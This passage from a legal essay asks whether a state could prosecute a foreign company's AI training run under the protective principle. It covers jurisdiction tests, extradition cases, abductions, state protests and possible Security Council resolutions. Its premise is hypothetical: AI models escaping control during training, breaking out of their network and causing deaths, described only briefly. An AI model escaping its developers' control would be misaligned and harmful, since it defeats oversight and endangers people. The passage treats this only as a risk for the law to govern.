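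The company in the permitted run has no such link, though it probably would if it sold access to its models in the claiming state. Resar approves of privacy laws that cover foreign companies only when they serve people in the regulating country or analyse those people's behaviour. This limit suits privacy because a company's customers are often the people it might harm, but it suits loss of control much less well. A company could escape jurisdiction by turning away customers in the claiming state, and a runaway model would be just as dangerous to the people there.

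The reckless run is a close case. The managers can foresee that an escaped model might cause damage in many countries, and foreseeable effects can link an offender to a state. However, no such effects have occurred yet, and Resar's example of French money forged in Spain suggests that a danger shared by all countries doesn't link the offender to each one. The attack run does create a link, because the company chose the claiming state as its target. By analogy with terrorism, it would probably also meet the conduct requirement.

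Resar admits that governments could manipulate her test too, but argues that it is less open to manipulation than the alternatives. She is probably right about laws against foreign speech, since many countries protect the speech that others want to punish. For AI, the test could give opposite results depending on whether a judge compared training with making weapons or with ordinary scientific research.

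### Results for the three runs

In the table, a run "passes" if the test would allow the claiming state to apply its criminal law to it.

| Test | Permitted private run | Reckless run after a documented loss of control | Run intended as an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list | Fails | Fails | Probably passes as terrorism or sabotage |
| Reasonableness | Probably fails, unless the state can prove a high risk | Probably passes | Passes |
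| Necessity or self-defence | Fails | Arguable as necessity if the host refuses to act; fails as self-defence | Passes if the attack is close and milder measures would not stop it |
| Resar's two-part test | Fails on both parts | Doubtful, with no state practice and a disputed link | Probably passes, by analogy with terrorism |

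## How other states would respond and what the claim could achieve

A claim that passed all four tests would still give the claiming state only jurisdiction to prescribe. Its police could not enter the host state, search the company's offices or shut down the data centre without the host's consent. Disabling the computers remotely would raise the same problem, because the damage would still happen on the host's soil. Britain has argued that no separate rule of sovereignty governs cyber operations, but it accepts that states may not use them to coerce one another over matters each is free to decide. A criminal statute would not justify an attack on the data centre, which would need its own justification under the UN Charter, such as self-defence or Security Council authorisation.

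### What a prosecutor could do in 100 days

If the training run lasts 100 days and crosses the threshold on day 29, the company has committed the offence and the claiming state has 71 days to act before the model is finished. A prosecutor with good evidence might get an indictment within a week, but an indictment would not stop the training. Article 12 of the Harvard draft would not let the state prosecute a foreigner it does not have in custody. Some countries try defendants in their absence, but a conviction would not stop the training either.

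The claiming state can arrest anyone from the company who lands at one of its airports, as the United States did with the Turkish businessman in Florida. But the company's staff don't need to go there, and they will stay away if the prosecutor announces the indictment. A secret indictment may lead to an arrest, but it can't persuade the company to stop.

A court could freeze the company's money in the claiming state just as quickly, but the company in the running example keeps none there. Some states could still reach the company's money. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Maduro's Capture Was Not a Legal "Law Enforcement Operation"* (2026) notes that American prosecutors use the federal wire fraud statute against foreigners whose only link to the country is that their dollars passed through American bank accounts. This is territorial jurisdiction, so a state whose banks the AI industry relies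 on needs the protective principle less, while a state without such banks gains much less from using that principle. Export controls on chips are also territorial, though the chips for the current run are already in the building.

The statute would have a better chance of affecting later runs. Resar reports that threats to enforce Chinese laws abroad have had a "chilling" effect even on people who never intended to visit China. A young engineer choosing between two employers might well refuse the one whose staff cannot safely travel to the claiming state or its allies. The strength of this effect would depend on which state made the claim. Being unable to visit the United States would damage most research careers, but few engineers would turn down a job because it kept them from visiting a small country with no AI industry.

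### Extradition and the case of Meng Wanzhou

If a suspect is abroad, the claiming state can ask the host state to extradite them. Most extradition treaties require dual criminality, meaning the conduct must be a serious crime in both countries, usually one punishable by at least a year in prison. Judges look at what the person did, so the offence can have a different name in each country. The host state would refuse because its own law permits the training. Some countries, including France, China and Brazil, also generally refuse to extradite their own citizens.

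A third country might be more willing to cooperate, but extradition would depend on its own law. Say the company's chief executive flies to a conference in country C, and the claiming state asks C for an arrest. A judge in C would first ask whether training a model without a safety approval is a crime there. If not, the chief executive goes free. If C requires approval only for training on its own soil, it may still refuse, because the European Convention on Extradition of 1957 allows a country to refuse when its own law would not cover the same kind of offence committed outside its territory. C would have to hand over the chief executive only if its law also covered foreign training runs. The claiming state therefore could not rely on extradition until other countries had copied its law.

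Interpol can circulate a request to find and hold a suspect, but each country decides what legal force to give it. Interpol's constitution also bars it from cases of a political or military character, and a host state would argue that a prosecution over AI risk was such a case.

The most relevant extradition case began on 1 December 2018, when Canadian officers arrested Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at Vancouver airport at the request of the United States. American prosecutors said that at a 2013 meeting in Hong Kong she had misled the bank HSBC about Huawei's business in Iran, which put the bank at risk of breaking American sanctions. Canada no longer had similar sanctions when it arrested her, and her lawyers argued that she had done nothing that was a crime there. In May 2020, a judge in British Columbia rejected this argument because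 the essence of the accusation was fraud on a bank, which is a crime in Canada. The judge was willing to consider the American sanctions as part of the background that explained the bank's risk.

If the United States had charged Meng only with doing business in Iran, and not with fraud, its extradition request would probably have failed. An AI company that falsely told its chip supplier or bank that it was forecasting the weather might also commit fraud under the law of almost any country. A company that trains openly under a licence would not have deceived them in this way.

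Meng's lawyers also argued that the United States had no jurisdiction under international law over what a Chinese citizen told a British bank in Hong Kong. The case ended without a final ruling from the judge when Meng reached an agreement with the American prosecutors on 24 September 2021. She flew home 1,028 days after her arrest. The company in the running example could complete ten 100-day runs in that time.

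Nine days after Canada arrested Meng at the United States' request, China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, and later charged them with spying. China denied that it was retaliating, but it released both men on the day Meng left Canada. A government asked to arrest the head of another country's leading AI company would consider this case, because it would face the retaliation while the state requesting the arrest would get most of the benefit.

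### Seizing a suspect abroad

In May 1960, Israeli agents kidnapped Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust, in Buenos Aires and flew him to Israel. Argentina complained to the UN Security Council, which asked Israel to make appropriate reparation. In August, the two governments declared the matter closed. The Jerusalem court that convicted Eichmann relied on the protective principle as well as universality, and held that the kidnapping did not prevent the trial. Few governments would excuse a kidnapping over the training of an AI model, which bears no comparison with Eichmann's crimes.

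Article 16 of the Harvard draft would have barred the trial unless Argentina consented. Under that article, a state that obtains a person by violating international law may not prosecute them without the consent of the state it wronged. By contrast, the Congressional Research Service's *The United States' Prosecution of Nicolás Maduro Moros* (2026) explains that American courts can try a defendant who was forcibly abducted, under two old Supreme Court decisions. They applied that rule to a man abducted from Mexico and to Manuel Noriega, the Panamanian ruler whom the United States captured by invading his country.

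On 3 January 2026, American forces seized Nicolás Maduro in Caracas, and the American ambassador told the Security Council that this was a law enforcement operation. Transnational Litigation Blog argues that this label makes no legal difference. The United States needed Venezuela's consent to enforce its law there, even though the indictment may be valid and an American court can try Maduro now that he is in the United States.

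The protective principle plays at most a minor role in the case against Maduro. His main argument is immunity. JURIST's *Ousted Venezuelan president Maduro and wife move to dismiss drug trafficking indictment* (2026) reports that he also argues that the narco-terrorism charge lacks a sufficient link to the United States. The Ninth Circuit accepts the same kind of objection in drug cases at sea. But the prosecutors allege that the cocaine was bound for the United States, which gives them a simpler answer than the protective principle. A Lowy Institute commentary on Maduro's seizure lists the principle, with passport fraud and espionage as examples, among the grounds for jurisdiction abroad.

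Even with military force, the United States has been slow to bring Maduro to trial. Prosecutors first indicted him in March 2020. Ciudad CCS's *Jueza de Nueva York evaluará inmunidad de Maduro el 17 de diciembre* reports that the judge will hear the immunity arguments on 17 December 2026, and Xinhua's *Maduro's defense lawyers asks U.S. to drop torture charge* (2026) gives 14 June 2027 as the trial date. Abducting an AI engineer would achieve less than capturing a ruler, because the company would have other engineers and the computers would keep running.

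### How protest and silence shape the law

A state that claims a new power is in effect proposing a rule of customary law, and other governments' reactions help to decide whether it becomes one. In 2018, the International Law Commission concluded that a failure to react over time can be evidence that states accept a practice as law, but only if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for it. The first arrest of a foreign engineer would plainly call for a reaction, while a statute that nobody has enforced may not call for much of one.

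Widespread protest can stop a rule from forming. According to the Commission, a rule that forms anyway does not bind a state that objected clearly and consistently from the start. A host state therefore has good reason to protest early, in legal terms, and more than once. Calling the arrest outrageous would not be enough, because that would not show whether the government thought the arrest was unlawful. Governments have often been vague about this, so the earlier disputes are useful mainly for showing what the protesters objected to.

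### The pipeline dispute of 1982

After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan restricted exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, which was building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. On 22 June 1982, the Commerce Department extended the controls to overseas subsidiaries of American firms and to independent foreign firms that used American technology under licence. A European manufacturer could now need the US government's permission to sell European-made equipment under a contract it had already signed.

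The European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R.* (1982) called the regulations unlawful because they interfered with companies in Europe that were not American nationals. The comments also objected to treating a machine as permanently American because its parts or designs came from the United States: "Goods and technology do not have any nationality." A government that claimed control over a foreign training run because the chips were designed in its country would meet the same objection.

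The comments then said that the protective principle had found "less than general acceptance". This needed no argument, because the United States had not relied on the principle and had issued the controls under its foreign policy powers instead of the national security powers in the same statute.

The District Court of The Hague went a little further that September. Sensor, a Dutch company with an American parent, had refused to deliver equipment bound for the Soviet Union. The court accepted that a state may act against conduct anywhere that endangers its security or its credit. But it held that the foreign policy interest behind the American rules did not qualify, and it ordered Sensor to deliver.

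The European remark about "less than general acceptance" is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from one side's legal argument and most European countries had long had protective laws of their own. The Dutch ruling is probably a better guide to European lawyers' objection, which was to stretching the principle beyond security. A claim based on a danger to the claiming state's survival would avoid that objection. But the European comments described the 1965 American version of the principle, which covers only acts that developed legal systems generally treat as crimes, and AI training is not one of them.

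Britain also prepared to order its companies to disobey. The trade minister, Peter Rees, told Parliament that he had applied the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 to the American controls as an "essential legal preliminary" (Hansard, 1982). In August, the government ordered four companies not to comply. France also ordered its companies to honour their contracts. Reagan lifted the controls on 13 November, less than five months after extending them. The countries resisting the controls were among the United States' closest allies, and they shared its view of the Soviet Union as a military threat.

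### Sanctions on Iran and Nord Stream 2

European governments made similar legal arguments against later American sanctions, with much less success. In May 2018, the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. It then restored secondary sanctions, which penalise foreigners for dealing with Iran even when no American takes part. The European Union, which still supported the agreement, said applying such sanctions abroad violated international law. It updated a 1996 regulation that forbids European companies to comply with certain American laws and prevents foreign judgments based on them from taking effect in Europe.

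Companies left Iran anyway. The French energy company Total gave up a large gas project because it could not risk losing its American financing. Britain, France and Germany created INSTEX, a company to handle trade with Iran without dollars. It completed a single transaction before it closed in 2023.

Nord Stream 2 was a gas pipeline from Russia to Germany. In December 2019, the US Congress authorised sanctions against the ships laying it, and the Swiss-based contractor Allseas stopped work the day after President Trump signed the law. Germany called the sanctions interference in its affairs, and in July 2020 the EU's foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell, repeated that sanctions of this kind were contrary to international law. Russian ships finished the pipeline in September 2021. It never opened, because Germany halted the approval process in February 2022, two days before Russia's full-scale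 invasion of Ukraine.

The European protests probably helped prevent a customary rule permitting secondary sanctions. They did not protect the companies, which cared more about access to American banks than about which government had the better legal argument. The United States can also argue that it is only deciding who may use its own market, which requires no jurisdiction over foreigners. A claiming state with that kind of economic power could delay an AI company whatever the protective principle allows, but without that power it could win the legal argument and still fail to delay the training run.

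### Two statements about Hong Kong

The UN Human Rights Council heard two joint statements on 30 June 2020, the day China adopted the National Security Law for Hong Kong. Cuba welcomed the law on behalf of 53 countries, according to *More than 50 Countries Welcomed the Adoption of the Law on Safeguarding National Security* (2020), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The UK's *Joint Statement on Xinjiang and Hong Kong* (2020) expressed "deep and growing concerns" on behalf of 27 countries. *Over 70 countries support China's national security legislation for HKSAR* (2020), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, also counts more than 20 countries that spoke in support during the same session.

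The 53 to 27 split was not a vote for a broad protective principle. Cuba argued that other states should not interfere in China's internal affairs, which has no bearing on whether China may punish an American for what he does in Los Angeles. The British statement also covered the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and more than 110 members of the United Nations signed neither statement.

The response on extradition is better evidence, because it required governments to change something. In *Hong Kong extradition treaty partners wait to see how national security law plays out*, Zheng counted 20 countries that had extradition agreements with Hong Kong. Arab News' *Hong Kong suspends pacts with Ireland, Netherlands as diplomatic row escalates* lists nine that had suspended theirs by November 2020: Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, Finland, the Netherlands and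 Ireland. France stopped ratifying an agreement that had not yet taken effect. Hong Kong suspended agreements in return, and its government's *Suspension of agreements on surrender of fugitive offenders* says it suspended the Dutch and Irish agreements on instructions from Beijing.

Their reasons varied. France noted that the law applied to French citizens and businesses, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2020). The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Strength in Numbers* attributes the British and Canadian decisions to the law's reach abroad and the chance that Hong Kong would pass suspects on to mainland China. But Germany acted after Hong Kong postponed an election and disqualified a dozen opposition candidates, and the Dutch foreign minister told parliament that EU members should act together, according to the campaign group Safeguard Defenders. Only some of the suspensions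 therefore count as objections to jurisdiction. The reasons hardly mattered to people Hong Kong wanted to arrest, because nine countries had stopped handing suspects over.

### Likely responses to an AI statute

No state has tried to prosecute anyone for a foreign training run, so how other states would respond can only be inferred from these disputes and from what governments have said about AI.

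The host state would almost certainly protest, and it would probably forbid its companies to comply, as Britain did in 1982. The United States has objected even to ordinary regulation. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. A threat to imprison American engineers would surely provoke a stronger response. But the US government's view of the danger changed in 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. A host government that was already worried might denounce the foreign statute in public but quietly send its own inspectors to the data centre, which would be a better result for the claiming state than a conviction.

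An ally of the claiming state would sympathize but do little to help. It might share intelligence or sign a joint statement about safety, but after what happened to Canada it would be much less likely to arrest anyone, especially if it bought chips or weapons from the host. Even Australia chose to cooperate with OpenAI after the company's models had entered Australian government websites.

Rival states with their own laboratories are harder to predict. A rival would welcome a halt to a competitor's training run, but the same rule would expose its own engineers to prosecution. China has both protested against American laws of this kind and copied them, and it could do both again. Copying seems more likely once the claiming state has arrested someone, because the rival's engineers would already be at risk and a matching statute would give the rival something to bargain with.

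Countries without frontier AI developers have the most to gain, since they share the risk and have no AI companies to lose. Some might support the claiming state openly. But the 53 countries that backed China over Hong Kong in 2020 mostly had no stake there and good reasons to please Beijing, and countries would have similar reasons to side with the host if it were China or the United States. Small states have also found a safer way to press such a claim. Vanuatu led the campaign for the International Court of Justice's climate opinion, which concerned what states owe one another and put no individual on trial. A similar opinion on the host's duty to prevent harm from AI would suit these countries better than issuing an arrest warrant for an engineer.

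Most governments would probably say nothing, as most did about Hong Kong. Their silence would not turn the claim into customary law, because the states most affected would have objected, and a country with no engineers at risk can say that the arrest never called for a response.

A public disaster would change this forecast more than anything else. If a model that escaped during training killed several hundred people in three countries, governments that now object to foreign interference would face voters asking why nobody had stopped it. The incidents of 2026 had no such effect, probably because they injured nobody. Evidence that other governments could check for themselves would also help, such as confirmation by the host's own testing body that a model had repeatedly broken out of its network. The claiming state would find less support if its own companies were training similar models.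 It would face far weaker protests if it first prosecuted managers who had hidden a reckless run from their own regulator, rather than a company that had done everything its government asked.

### A Security Council resolution on AI

Most of these difficulties arise because training is a crime in one country and lawful in another. The Security Council has dealt with similar problems by ordering every state to criminalise the same conduct, notably in Resolutions 1373 and 1540.

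The UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington. It requires all states to make financing terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' assets. A 1999 treaty already contained similar duties, but only four countries had joined it at the time of the attacks. The Council made the treaty's central obligation binding on all states. Resolution 1540, also adopted unanimously, on 28 April 2004, requires states to outlaw the making, acquisition or possession of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by private groups, and to control the materials used to make them.

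A resolution of this kind on AI would solve several of the claiming state's problems. Training without the required safeguards would be a crime in the host state and in every country the chief executive might visit, so the dual criminality requirement would no longer block extradition. The engineers could not say that they had obeyed their own law. The host state would have to police the training run, so the claiming state would seldom need the protective principle, just as the 1929 convention reduced the need for it against forgers.

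Resolution 1373 did not define terrorism, and some governments wrote definitions that covered their peaceful opponents. A resolution on "dangerous AI" would invite the same abuse unless it precisely described the conduct it covered, but a description based on computing power would soon be out of date. Several governments also objected to Resolution 1540 in 2004, arguing that the Security Council's fifteen members should not write laws for all other states.

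The larger obstacle is the veto. A resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on such binding measures. American and Chinese companies train most of the leading models, and either government could veto any limit on its own industry. In September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that the United States "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. China has been more supportive of the United Nations' role and proposed a world organisation for AI in July 2025, but it presented this as a way to cooperate and share the technology, which is very different from criminal limits on training.

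No permanent member vetoed Resolution 1540, partly because it restricted them so little. It did not limit their own nuclear arsenals, and it defines a non-state actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", so a government's licensed contractors fall outside its prohibitions. An AI resolution with the same definition could make it a crime everywhere to steal a model's weights, to train a frontier model in secret, or to help a terrorist group obtain one. It might also require each government to license and monitor training runs on its territory. After a serious incident, the United States and China might both vote for such a resolution, since neither would have to give up anything it wants to do.

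Such a resolution would not cover the company in the running example, which has its government's permission. At most, it would require the host state to examine the run properly before allowing it. The Council could forbid licensed runs only if the United States and China accepted the same limits on their own companies. They might do so if each came to fear an accident in the other's laboratories more than it valued its own lead, but they could then settle most of the matter by treaty and would have little need of the Council.
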